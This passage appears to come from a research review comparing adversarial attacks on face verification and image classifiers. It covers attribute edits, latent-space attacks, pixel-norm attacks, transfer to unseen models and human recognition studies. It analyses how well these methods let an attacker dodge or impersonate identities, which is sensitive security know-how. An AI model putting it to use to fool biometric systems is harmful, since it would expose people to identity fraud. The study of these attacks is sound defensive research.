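Shapira and colleagues tested BoundStyle and the perturbation-based version of DiffPrivate on seven undefended verification models, using 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 156 from VGG-Face. The goal was dodging, so robust accuracy here is the share of same-person pairs that a model still accepted after the attacker altered one photograph.

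At BoundStyle's largest radius, 3, average robust accuracy fell to about 46% on LFW and 37% on VGG-Face. At DiffPrivate's largest radius, 6, it fell to about 35.5% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face. Before the attacks, the models accepted at least 97% of the pairs.

These attacks succeed less often than SemanticAdv, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Shapira and colleagues set the FPR at 1%, which is 10 to 100 times the rates in the SemanticAdv table. That makes impersonation easier but dodging harder. They also put a hard limit on the latent change, whereas SemanticAdv could mix its features freely between the two versions of the face.

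Longer searches would not have helped the attacks much. With a ResNet model on LFW, extending BoundStyle from 30 to 50 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 39.5% to 38.8%, and extending DiffPrivate from 70 to 250 steps at a radius of 5 lowered it only from 41.7% to 41.2%. The main constraint on each attack was therefore its limit on the latent change, so the sizes of these limits largely determine which attack looks stronger.

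Shapira and colleagues ran no pixel-norm attack on the undefended models, so their results can't show whether PGD or CW would have done better on the same pairs.

### Why a latent radius can't be converted into ε

A pixel budget sets the same limit on every photograph. With ε = 8/255, no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. But the effect of a latent radius depends on the generator, the face and the direction of the change.

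Suppose a generator takes a latent code with two numbers, u and v, and outputs an image with two pixel values, 0.5u and 0.02v. Raising u by 1 changes the image by 0.5, while raising v by 1 changes it by 0.02, even though both changes have length 1 in the latent space. In a real generator, the effect of each direction also varies from face to face.

The units of latent distance are also arbitrary. A generator defined as G′(z) = G(z/10) produces the same images as G from latent codes ten times as large, so an attack with a radius of 3 on G would need a radius of 30 on G′ to reach the same faces. BoundStyle's 3 and DiffPrivate's 6 can't be compared directly, because they are distances in different latent spaces.

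A researcher could instead measure the pixel distance between each photograph and its edited version, then use that distance as PGD's limit. Joshi and colleagues did this, which let PGD choose any image within the distance, including a vast number that no generator would produce. A separate $l_2$ limit for each photograph would be less extreme than one $l_\infty$ limit for all of them, but PGD could still add noise up to that limit.

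### What an equal comparison would hold fixed

Shapira and colleagues also compared their two attacks with running time fixed at six seconds per photograph. DiffPrivate had no limit on the size of its change, yet the ResNet model accepted 98.6% of the LFW pairs. BoundStyle with a radius of 3 reduced this to 50.9%. DiffPrivate needs many steps to have any effect. In a separate test, robust accuracy was still 98.2% after 10 steps but fell to 51.9% after 50.

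Comparing attacks at equal time makes sense for someone who has to generate thousands of them to train a model. Equal time matters less for measuring how vulnerable a model is because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

A better comparison matches the two attacks by how well people still recognise the face. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants recognised about 85% of the unaltered same-person pairs, and they recognised fewer pairs as the edits grew. These results allow a rough match between the attacks. The robust accuracies below are averages over the seven models.

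| Attack and radius | Pairs that people recognised | Robust accuracy, LFW | Robust accuracy, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2% | 94.6% | 51.3% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 35.4% | 16.3% |

When people recognise the faces about equally often under both attacks, DiffPrivate is stronger in five of the six comparisons and about even in the sixth. The result at equal running time is the opposite. The matching is approximate because each recognition figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points and combines both datasets. DiffPrivate's advantage also fits the evidence that it adds faint pixel noise, which can fool a model without making the face harder for people to recognise.

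The same method could compare PGD or CW fairly with an attribute attack. All the attacks would use the same photographs, model, threshold and goal, and have the same number of tries. Each would run until more steps stopped helping, and researchers would subtract the errors that the generator causes by redrawing a face without editing it. They would then raise each attack's budget in stages and plot its success rate against the share of people who still give the right answer.

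Researchers should also check whether people and the model fail on the same pictures. At BoundStyle's largest radius, people recognised only 33.2% of the altered pairs, and the models rejected more than half. The model could therefore have been wrong where a person was right in at most about a third of cases.

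## Why do more adjustable values make an attack stronger?

An attacker who can adjust more values can combine more small effects on the model's output. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, a search over three facial attributes fooled a gender classifier far more often than a search over one. The strength of an attack also depends on which values the attacker can adjust, because one value that changes something the model relies on can do more damage than a hundred that don't.

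### Accuracy by number of attributes

The table shows how often each classifier was still right after the attack. In the age-classifier experiments, a gender slider replaced the age slider.

| Generator | Adjustable attributes | Gender classifier | Age classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one slider | Eyeglasses | 52% | 70% |
| Fader Network, one slider | Age (or gender) | 35% | 61% |
| Fader Network, one slider | Nose shape | 14% | 48% |
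| Fader Network, three sliders | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 12% |
| Fader Network, three sliders | Age (or gender), chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 7% |
| Fader Network, three sliders | Eyeglasses, age (or gender), smiling | 3% | 28% |
| Cascade of three networks | Eyeglasses, age (or gender), nose shape | 18% | 30% |
| Cascade of three networks | Age (or gender), nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 42% |
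| Cascade of three networks | Eyeglasses, nose shape, eye shape | – | 31% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | – |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | – |

Joshi and colleagues' table shows that multi-attribute attacks are more powerful than single-attribute ones, although their discussion says that "single-attribute semantic attacks are more powerful than multi-attribute attacks". They probably swapped the two terms by mistake, because the next sentence explains why more degrees of freedom should help the attacker.

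The three-slider networks beat every slider tested alone on both classifiers, but Joshi and colleagues never tested chubbiness, pale skin or smiling alone, so one of these could account for most of the drop in accuracy. The same result may also be possible without combining the sliders. Eyeglasses alone left 52% of the answers correct and age alone left 35%. If the two attacks failed independently of each other, an attacker who tried them separately would leave 0.52 × 0.35, or about 18%. Adding a smile slider that left 16% on its own would bring that down to 3%, matching the three-slider network.

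Adding sliders did not always strengthen the attack, even though the attacker can leave an extra slider alone. Editing nose shape alone reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to 14%, but the cascade that added eyeglasses and age reduced it only to 18%. In a cascade, the photograph has to pass through two more generators, and the search has to find good values for all three sliders at once. The same combination did help against the age classifier, reducing its accuracy to 30% instead of 48%.

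AttGAN with five attributes was a weaker attack than any single Fader slider, perhaps because Joshi and colleagues allowed AttGAN's values a narrower range. Adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute then lowered the classifier's accuracy by 31 percentage points. Some of that drop probably came from the search getting stuck less often, since the ten random draws had shown that the original five attributes could already fool the classifier on most faces.

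### The arithmetic for a linear classifier

Suppose a picture has 100 pixel values and an age classifier multiplies each by 0.1 and adds them up, then subtracts a constant. It outputs "young" if the result is positive. The attacker may change any pixel value by at most ε = 0.1. Lowering all 100 values by 0.1 lowers the score by

$$100\times0.1\times0.1=1.0,$$

while an attacker who controls only 4 pixels can lower it by

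$$4\times0.1\times0.1=0.04.$$

If the picture starts with a score of 0.5, the attacker with 100 pixels succeeds easily, but the attacker with 4 pixels would need an ε of 1.25, which is more than the full range from black to white. The number of values matters here only because the change to each one is limited. Without that limit, changing a single pixel would be enough.

An attribute slider changes many pixels together. Imagine a brightness slider that darkens all 100 pixels by up to 0.1. This one adjustable value can lower the score by 1.0, as much as adjusting every pixel separately. A slider that darkens 50 pixels and brightens the other 50 by the same amount has no effect on the score. So the strength of one slider depends on how well its pattern of changes lines up with the classifier's weights. That could explain why attacks with a single Fader slider left anywhere from 14% to 52%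 of the gender classifier's answers correct.

### An experiment with artificial digits

Face generators differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number of adjustable values, so Joshi and colleagues also built a small artificial task. They took one handwritten example of each digit, shrank it to 10 by 10 pixels and added random noise to produce 500 pictures. A two-layer network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and classified 99.6% of test pictures correctly.

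The attacker has k adjustable values, which form the vector δ. They act through a matrix U with 100 rows and k columns. Each column is a pattern of pixel changes with length 1, at right angles to the others. Joshi and colleagues compared an additive attack with a multiplicative one:

$$\tilde x=x+U\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde x=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,U^{T}x$$

Joshi and colleagues wrote the added term as UUᵀδ, which can produce the same pictures but requires a δ with 100 entries instead of k. The additive attack adds some amount of each pattern to the picture. The multiplicative attack measures how much of each pattern the picture already contains, rescales those k amounts, and rebuilds the picture from only the rescaled amounts. They also ran both attacks with a rectified linear unit (ReLU) at the end, which sets every negative pixel value to zero.

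Accuracy fell as k grew. The additive attack was stronger than the multiplicative one at every k, and the ReLU weakened both. Joshi and colleagues concluded that a more nonlinear transformation generally makes a weaker attack. They found this somewhat surprising and left it for future work.

I would not generalise from this to face generators.

The multiplicative attack is linear in the attacker's values, since doubling every entry of δ doubles the output. It may be weak because rescaling barely changes a pattern that the picture hardly contains. The ReLU cancels any change that pushes a pixel below zero, and much of a digit picture is black background. Nonlinearity alone need not weaken an attack. Replacing each entry of δ with its cube makes the additive attack nonlinear, but the attack can still produce exactly the same pictures.

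### A bound on the classifier's error

Joshi and colleagues also proved a theorem about the additive attack. They adapted the proof from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, which covers attackers who can change every pixel. The theorem uses these quantities:

- The label y is +1 or −1, and a picture with label y equals yθ* plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The vector θ* is the average picture of the +1 class.
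- The classifier outputs the sign of ⟨ŵ, x⟩, the weighted sum of the pixels, where the weight vector ŵ has length 1.
- U holds the attacker's k patterns, and ε is the most that any pixel may change.
- ‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ is the classifier's strongest response to any one pattern.
- ‖U‖_{∞,1} is the largest possible sum of the absolute entries of Uᵀv when every entry of v lies between −1 and 1.
- β is the robust classification error, the probability that the attacker can reach at least one misclassified version of a random picture.

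Theorem 1 then states that

$$\beta\le\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle\hat w,\theta^\star\rangle-k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat w^{T}U\|_\infty\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that ⟨ŵ, θ*⟩ is at least as large as the term subtracted from it. The difference is the classifier's average margin minus an upper limit on how far the attacker can lower the score.

The proof has four steps:

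1. An attack succeeds if it can lower the score by at least the picture's own margin, y⟨ŵ, x⟩.
2. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the absolute values of the attacker's k amounts add up to at most ‖U‖_{∞,1} ε. Each amount on its own therefore has the same limit.
3. If all k amounts reached that limit, and the classifier responded to every pattern as strongly as to the worst one, the score would fall by k‖U‖_{∞,1}‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ ε.
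4. The margin follows a normal distribution with mean ⟨ŵ, θ*⟩ and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits the probability that it is smaller than this fall.

The third step makes the bound looser than it needs to be. The second step already limits the sum of the k amounts, so they can't all reach the limit together. Using the limit on the sum directly bounds the fall by ‖U‖_{∞,1}‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ ε, without the factor k.

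For the classifier with 100 equal weights, an attacker with 4 pixels has ‖U‖_{∞,1} = 4 and ‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ = 0.1, so the printed formula allows a fall of 4 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.16. The true value is 0.04, which the formula gives without the k. For all 100 pixels, the printed formula gives 100 instead of 1.0. For the brightness slider, k is 1, so both versions give the correct 1.0.

In their commentary, Joshi and colleagues say the bound contains √k where the earlier result has √d, with d the number of pixels. The bound they printed contains k. The corresponding lemma by Schmidt and colleagues contains ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and neither root. The √d appears in a later theorem, because that sum is at most √d for a weight vector of length 1. For example, 100 weights of 0.1 sum to 10, which is √100.

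If the average margin in this example is 3 and σ is 1, the inequality limits the error to at most 1.1% without an attack. Using the actual drops in the score, the limit rises to 1.3% for an attacker who can change 4 pixels and to 13.5% for one who can change all 100.

The theorem assumes a linear classifier, two Gaussian classes, a limit on every pixel, and patterns that are the same for every picture. The last two assumptions don't hold for the attribute attack, which has no pixel limit and uses a generator that draws different glasses on different faces. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error. This can reassure a defender, but it can't prove that the actual error rises with k or, despite the claim in the paper's abstract, that adversarial examples exist.

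### Random subspaces in real networks

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the same idea on networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They ran PGD but let it change the picture only within a randomly chosen subspace, such as a random set of pixel values. If m of the n dimensions are free, they found that the success rate depended almost entirely on

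$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/q},\qquad\frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

for $l_p$ limits with p greater than 1. For an $l_\infty$ limit, q is 1, so halving the number of free pixels has the same effect as halving ε. For an $l_2$ limit, q is 2, and the attacker loses less. The linear example follows the $l_\infty$ rule exactly: 4 of 100 pixels with ε = 0.1 do as much as all 100 with ε = 0.004. On the ImageNet network, the success rate dropped substantially only when PGD could change fewer than about 10% of the pixel values.

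By this rule, changing three random pixel values should be useless against a face classifier. A photograph in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues has 196,608 values. Even with their large budget of 1.74, changing three of them would be equivalent to changing every value by about 0.00003, or roughly one three-hundredth of a brightness step. Yet the gender classifier kept only 1% to 3% of its correct answers when the attack adjusted three attribute sliders.

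So the number of sliders can't fully explain their strength. Each slider changes thousands of pixels together, in a pattern that the generator's training has tied to a visible property of faces. Godfrey and colleagues pointed out that carefully chosen subspaces can probably beat random ones, and a trained generator provides such a choice.

### When fewer values help

More adjustable values also make the search harder, especially for an attacker who sees only the model's final answers. *qFool*, the method in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019), estimates the gradient by adding random noise to a picture and checking how the answer changes. A given number of noise samples covers a small subspace more densely than the full pixel space, so searching in a subspace takes fewer queries to reach a perturbation of a given size.

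Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, searched the latent code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. They worried that so few dimensions would leave the attacker too few directions. Instead of using the decoder's output as the adversarial picture, they add the difference between two outputs to the original photograph $x_0$:

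$$x^*=x_0+G(z)-G(z_0)$$

$z_0$ is the photograph's own code, and z is the code that the attack changes. Khine and colleagues say that this expands the search from k dimensions to as many as 2k. Their theorem proves that the set of all differences between two outputs has at most 2k dimensions, but not that it has more than k. In an attack on one photograph, $z_0$ never changes, so the attacker still has only the k entries of z to adjust. The clearer benefit is that the search starts from the exact photograph, because the two outputs cancel when z equals $z_0$.

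In tests, searching the small latent space preserved the original photograph better than CGBA, a similar search in pixel space. Both methods had to make an ImageNet network give a chosen wrong answer. After 10,000 queries, the structural similarity to the original (1 means identical) averaged 0.960 for the latent search and 0.326 for CGBA.

### From one weight to 200,704

An attacker with gradients doesn't have to estimate directions by trial and error, so a large space is much easier to search. SemanticAdv uses gradients in this way. Qiu and colleagues compared two versions of the attack, one that mixes two attribute vectors with a single weight and one that mixes two of StarGAN's feature maps with a separate weight for every feature value.

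The attacker can adjust 200,704 weights at StarGAN's middle feature map, over five times the photograph's 37,632 pixel values. The later layers have even more in the architecture Choi and colleagues published. The success rates below are for impersonation against one of the four verification networks.

| What the attack mixes | Weights | FPR of one in a thousand | FPR of one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
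| Attribute vectors | 1 | 0.08% | 0% |
| First feature map after shrinking | 200,704 | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second feature map after shrinking | 200,704 | 100% | 98.44% |
| Last feature map before enlarging | 200,704 | 100% | 99.45% |
| Feature map after the first enlargement | 401,408 | 100% | 97.58% |
| Feature map after the second enlargement | 802,816 | 99.69% | 73.52% |

A success rate of 0.08% on 1,280 faces is one success. On all four networks, mixing the attribute vectors had the same success rate as the plain edit with no search, so adjusting the single weight did not help.

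Qiu and colleagues suggested that the feature maps work better because they offer more freedom, and that too little freedom might explain the blurry faces that Joshi and colleagues produced. The jump from 1 weight to 200,704 fits this explanation, but the differences between layers don't. Once the attacker has plenty of weights, their place in the network matters more than their number. At the stricter FPR, three maps with the same number of weights range from about 60% to 99%, and the map with four times as many reaches only 74%.

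Many of the weights must also be redundant. The output has only 37,632 values, so small changes to the weights can move it in at most 37,632 independent directions. That could be enough to control every pixel if the smoothness penalty and the limits on the weights didn't prevent it.

### Does the power come from the attribute or the freedom?

Most of the evidence suggests that the attack's strength comes from its adjustable values. The edit alone almost never fools the verification network, and once the search over weights is added, the choice of attribute hardly matters at an FPR of one in a thousand. Qiu and colleagues edited the face with StarGAN and then ran an ordinary CW attack on the result. This also succeeded every time against the network it was made for, which shows that adjusting the pixels can make up for the weakness of the edit just as well as adjusting the weights.

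The attribute still determines which features the search can use and how far each can move. A useful control would keep those ranges the same size but replace the differences that the attribute edit creates between the two feature maps with random ones. If the attack worked equally well, the attribute would be doing little more than disguising it. If the attack became much weaker, the attribute would be steering the search towards features that matter for recognition.

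At an FPR of one in ten thousand, success does vary by attribute. Edits that open the mouth slightly or arch the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time on some networks, while edits that add pale skin or eyeglasses succeeded more often. Qiu and colleagues took this to mean that the networks handle changes in local shape better than changes in colour. Another possible explanation is the number of adjustable values. Paler skin alters most of the face, so the search has many more features to adjust than it does with a slightly open mouth.

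## Which attack carries over better to models the attacker cannot see?

Several newer attribute attacks fool unseen face models more often than the pixel-norm attacks tested alongside them. The evidence for SemanticAdv is mixed. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2020 that it transferred much better than CW, but it usually did worse than PGD in two later comparisons by other teams.

### Why a broad edit might transfer

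A pixel-norm attack uses anything that lowers the source model's score, including patterns that no other model responds to. Suppose two age classifiers each compute a weighted sum of four pixels and output "young" when the sum is positive. The source model has weights (1, 1, 3, 0), and the unseen model has weights (1, 1, 0, 3). Both use the first two pixels, and each also uses one pixel that the other ignores. Both give the same picture a score of 0.4.

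With ε = 0.1, the pixel attack darkens the first three pixels by 0.1 each. The source model's score falls by 0.5 to −0.1, which changes its output to "old". The unseen model doesn't use the third pixel, so its score falls only to 0.2 and its output stays "young". An edit that darkens only the first two pixels, by 0.25 each, lowers both scores to −0.1 and changes both outputs to "old". This edit transfers because it changes only pixels that both models use, but it has to change them two and a half times as much as the pixel attack does.

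Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Transfer Attack* that pixel gradients exploit fine textures specific to one network architecture, while a generator's decoder turns small changes in a latent code into smooth, broad changes in the picture. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *IDATA* that pixel attacks overfit the source model's decision boundary. Their attack changes only the coarse components of a diffusion model's latent.

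The argument is weaker for SemanticAdv, whose 200,704 mixing weights give it plenty of room to fit one model's quirks.

### SemanticAdv's transfer depends on the threshold

Qiu and colleagues made adversarial images against one verification network and tested them on three others. All four were residual networks trained on the same collection of faces, with 50 or 101 layers and either a softmax or a cosine loss. R-101-S is the 101-layer softmax network, for example, and R-50-C is the 50-layer cosine network. A false positive rate (FPR) defines each threshold, both the one the attack aims for and the one the unseen model applies.

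| FPR when making the image | FPR when testing it | SemanticAdv | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | One in a thousand | 1.8% to 23.6% | 0.5% to 8.0% |
| One in ten thousand | One in a thousand | 61.7% to 88.8% | 21.8% to 61.7% |
| One in ten thousand | One in ten thousand | 0% to 0.5% | – |

The ranges cover the pairs of different networks, but the middle row includes only images made on the two softmax networks. SemanticAdv had a higher success rate than CW on every pair. In the middle setting, for example, 83.7% of the SemanticAdv images made on R-101-S succeeded against R-50-C, compared with 57.9% of the CW images.

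The rows differ widely because nothing in SemanticAdv pushes a face closer to the target once it passes the threshold it was made for. A slightly different network can easily place that face outside its own threshold. On R-101-S, aiming for a distance of 0.60 instead of 1.24 leaves a margin for such differences between networks.

That margin disappears when the unseen model also uses a strict threshold. R-50-C accepts distances up to 1.45 at its looser threshold and 0.86 at its stricter one. It accepted 83.7% of the R-101-S images at the looser threshold and none at the stricter one, so the accepted images must have had distances between 0.86 and 1.45.

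SemanticAdv may also have benefited from having up to 17 tries per face, while CW had one. When both FPRs were one in a thousand, 3.2% of CW's images transferred from R-101-S to the 50-layer softmax network, compared with 10.8% of SemanticAdv's. If 17 CW images each had an independent 3.2% chance, at least one would succeed on 42% of faces. The real gain would be smaller, but even a fraction of it would be enough to match SemanticAdv's rate. An attacker who can't test images on the unseen model would have to submit several to benefit from the extra tries.

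Editing the face with StarGAN and then running CW transferred only a little better than CW alone. With images made on R-101-S in the middle setting, the combination succeeded 57.0% to 69.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% to 61.7% for CW and 83.7% to 88.8% for SemanticAdv. The visible attribute therefore contributed little to transfer, and searching through the generator's features contributed more, unless SemanticAdv's advantage came from its extra tries.

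SemanticAdv outperformed the best pixel-norm attack on two commercial verification services, succeeding 67.7% of the time compared with 56.1% on one, and 36.5% compared with 30% on the other. Both attacks were tested at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

### A retest with different results

Jia and colleagues compared their attack, Adv-Attribute, with others, including SemanticAdv. They used three networks: IR152, which has 152 layers; MobileFace, a compact network designed for phones; and FaceNet. For each test, they made images using two networks and tried them on the third.

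They also tested MI-FGSM, a version of PGD designed to transfer better. It follows a running total of past gradients instead of the current gradient alone:

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

A direction that recurs across steps builds up in m, while one that appears at only one step soon matters less. The constant μ sets how much of m carries over to the next step.

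These are the success rates on FFHQ, a collection of high-quality face photographs:

| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 19.3% | 21.8% | 2.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 21.0% | 11.9% | 3.4% |
| CW | 16.3% | 16.2% | 2.0% |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3% | 49.9% | 31.9% |

SemanticAdv beat both PGD and CW only on FaceNet. The same was true on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA.

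Adv-Attribute and SemanticAdv both edit attributes, yet on IR152 Adv-Attribute comes first in the table and SemanticAdv last, so editing attributes can't by itself explain transfer. Adv-Attribute's methods for choosing an attribute and balancing its two losses can't explain it either, because removing either method lowered its score by less than four percentage points in every test. Most of the advantage must come from the basic design, which adds learned noise to StyleGAN's attribute directions.

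### What could explain the conflict

SemanticAdv's success rates in the retest, 5.8% to 19.4% across both datasets, fall within the 1.8% to 23.6% that Qiu and colleagues found when they made and tested images at the same FPR. CW's results changed more, with its highest success rate rising from 8.0% in the original tests to 28.2% in the retest.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
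| Source models | One | Two |
| Unseen model | Another residual network, trained on the same faces | A network with a different design |
| Faces | 1,280 people from CelebA | 1,000 pairs each from FFHQ and CelebA-HQ |
| FPR in the test | One in a thousand or one in ten thousand | One in a hundred |
| Pixel attack in the transfer tests | CW, with a penalty on large changes | Four attacks, with ε = 0.3 |
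| Tries for SemanticAdv | Up to 17 | Not specified |

The looser FPR makes impersonation easier for every attack, which could account for some of CW's improvement, but SemanticAdv hardly improved at the same FPR.

The pixel budget probably matters more. Jia and colleagues set ε to 0.3 without giving the pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the budget was more than nine times the common 8/255. In the original tests, CW's objective penalized every change, which tends to produce images that barely fool the source model.

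Using two source models could also help pixel noise in particular. In the four-pixel example, an attack that must fool two models with different quirks benefits more from changing the pixels both models use. Attribute edits would gain less from a second source model if they already relied mostly on shared features.

SemanticAdv may also have tried fewer edits per face in the retest, or aimed for a distance that left less margin, since Jia and colleagues specify neither the number of edits nor the target distance. The choice of photographs is a less likely explanation, because SemanticAdv, PGD and CW all did better on CelebA-HQ than on FFHQ.

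One could test these explanations by giving every attack the same source models and number of tries, and running each until it reaches the same distance inside the source model's threshold, but neither team did this.

### SAA-StarGAN's 80.5%

Khedr and colleagues compared SemanticAdv with pixel-norm attacks again while testing SAA-StarGAN, which ranks the attributes before editing them. They generated adversarial images on one source model, either FaceNet or ArcFace, and tested each set on nine other models at an FPR of 0.1%. PGD and MI-FGSM ran for 40 steps with a budget of 8/255. The table shows impersonation rates over the 18 source-target pairs.

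| Attack | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA-StarGAN, one attribute | 50.5% | 27.6% | 80.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.0% | 12.4% | 69.7% |
| PGD | 33.0% | 10.4% | 61.7% |
| SemanticAdv | 30.3% | 9.9% | 51.5% |

SemanticAdv beat PGD in five of the 18 combinations and MI-FGSM in two. This test used one source model and a modest pixel budget, so the two-model design and large ε of the Adv-Attribute test can't fully explain SemanticAdv's poor results. Replacing CW with a stronger pixel attack seems to be enough to reverse the original ranking on most models.

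The 80.5% in the abstract is SAA-StarGAN's best impersonation result, for transfer from ArcFace to IR50-CosFace. The two networks have the same basic architecture, which Khedr and colleagues say makes transfer easier. MI-FGSM, the best pixel-norm attack on the same pair, reached 69.7%, which is 10.8 points lower. The 35.5-point advantage over existing methods claimed in the abstract is the gap to SemanticAdv.

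SAA-StarGAN still beat MI-FGSM in all 18 combinations. Changing a second attribute altered the face more but made the attack transfer less well every time.

Khedr and colleagues also tested the black-box version of SAA-StarGAN, which needs the unseen model's similarity scores but no source model. Starting with the highest-ranked attributes raised average impersonation success by 13 to 29.8 points over a modified SemanticAdv that chose attributes at random. That advantage requires repeated access to the scores, which many real systems don't provide.

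### Transfer scores for BoundStyle and DiffPrivate

Shapira and colleagues summarised transfer among their seven verification models in one number. Let $s_{ij}$ be the success rate against model j of images made on model i. The transfer score is

$$T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ii}},\qquad N=7.$$

The transfer score is an attack's success rate on other models divided by its success rate on its source model. An attack that fools its source model on 60% of pairs and the other models on 45% scores 0.75, and a score of 1 means that the attack works as well on unseen models as on its source. At their largest budgets, BoundStyle scored 0.76 on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 0.86 on VGG-Face, while DiffPrivate scored 0.43 and 0.68.

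DiffPrivate transferred especially poorly between architectures. SwinT, the only transformer among the seven models, accepted 49% of same-person LFW pairs when the attacker had its weights, but 90% to 97% when the attacker used the convolutional networks to make the images. This fits the earlier evidence that DiffPrivate depends partly on hidden pixel noise.

The score measures how much of an attack's strength survives, which isn't the same as how often it succeeds. DiffPrivate was stronger on the source models. Multiplying each attack's average white-box success by its transfer score gives a rough estimate of its success on unseen models:

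| Dataset | BoundStyle | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 54% × 0.76 ≈ 41% | 65% × 0.43 ≈ 28% |
| VGG-Face | 63% × 0.86 ≈ 54% | 84% × 0.68 ≈ 57% |

On VGG-Face, then, the two attacks probably fooled unseen models about equally often, despite the difference in their scores.

DiffPrivate stops as soon as it succeeds, which may also have lowered its score, since an image that barely fools one model is less likely to fool another. When Shapira and colleagues turned early stopping off and ran the attack for 20 to 70 steps, the LFW score ranged from 0.53 to 0.61 and was highest at 70. They concluded that long searches weren't making the attack overfit. They cautioned against comparing these scores directly with the main ones, but the rise from 0.43 suggests that early stopping explains part of the gap to BoundStyle's 0.76.

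A high transfer score can also mean the edit changed the face too much. If the face no longer looks like the same person, every accurate model should reject it, and the attack will appear to transfer perfectly. BoundStyle's scores come from its largest radius, where people recognised only about a third of the altered pairs. Transfer scores at a smaller radius, where people still recognise most of the faces, would be better evidence of a weakness the models share.

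### Latent attacks against modern pixel attacks

Shapira and colleagues didn't test whether pixel-norm attacks transfer, and the pixel attacks in the earlier face studies are now old. Shaar and colleagues made a newer comparison, but they used 1,000 everyday photographs, not faces. Their Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) changes the image's code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder over 150 steps. At each step it tests four randomly resized and cropped versions of the picture, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact alignment of pixels. It also penalises pixel changes above 16/255 and periodically smooths the change to the code.

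P2FA and BFA, the strongest pixel attacks from the same source model, disrupt a model's internal features instead of just its final output. The table shows the average success of images made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, against the other models.

| Attack | Four unseen convolutional networks | Four transformer-based models |
|---|---|---|
| LTA | 91% | 86% |
| P2FA | 94% | 68% |
| BFA | 92% | 73% |
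| An older diffusion attack | 50% | 42% |

LTA was slightly behind on models similar to its source and well ahead on models with a different design, as expected from the shared-features argument. When VGG-16 was the source, LTA led on every unseen model. The older diffusion attack also searched a generative model's latent space, but transferred poorly to both groups.

LTA leads, but it also changes the picture more. It penalizes changes above 16/255 rather than forbidding them, and its published image-quality score implies a typical change of about 20 brightness steps out of 255, more than the 16 that a strict limit would allow.

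The smoothing experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that broad changes transfer better. Searching the latent code without smoothing or the other additions gave an average success rate of 96.8%. Adding smoothing alone, which removes fine detail from the change, reduced it to 82.0%. Smoothing also made the overall change smaller, which may have caused the drop. To find out whether broad changes transfer better, researchers would have to compare broad and fine changes of the same size.

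In 2026, Ahmadieh and Karimian reported that DiffAttack had an average success rate of 84.86% when it used three source face recognition models to attack a fourth, at a false positive rate of 1%. They reported an advantage of 15.28% over noise-based attacks and 5.21% over other semantic attacks. DiffAttack's loss moves the face's embedding towards the target person on all three source models and away from the original person. The easiest way to lower the loss on all three may be to make the face really look more like the target.

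## Do edited faces look natural and still show the same person?

Attribute attacks can produce convincing photographs when the edits are small, but there is much less evidence that the photographs still show the same person. When Shapira and colleagues tested BoundStyle, their StyleGAN3 attack, on human participants, most of its edits reduced people's ability to recognise a face more than the models' ability.

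### Three standards that papers mix

Jia and colleagues call their faces "natural and imperceptible", although their attack can add glasses or a moustache. Such descriptions run together three separate standards:

- **Invisibility:** a viewer who sees the original and the altered picture side by side can't tell them apart.
- **Naturalness:** a viewer who sees only the altered picture takes it for an ordinary photograph.
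- **Same correct answer:** the picture still shows a woman, a young man or the same person, depending on the model's task.

Pixel-norm attacks aim for changes that people can't see, and such changes leave the face looking natural and showing the same person. Attribute attacks make visible changes and aim to keep the face looking natural. This doesn't guarantee that it still shows the same person, since a photograph of somebody else also looks natural.

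Song and colleagues define unrestricted adversarial examples in terms of both naturalness and the correct answer. No formula can test either, so researchers have to ask people.

### Which picture looks more reasonable?

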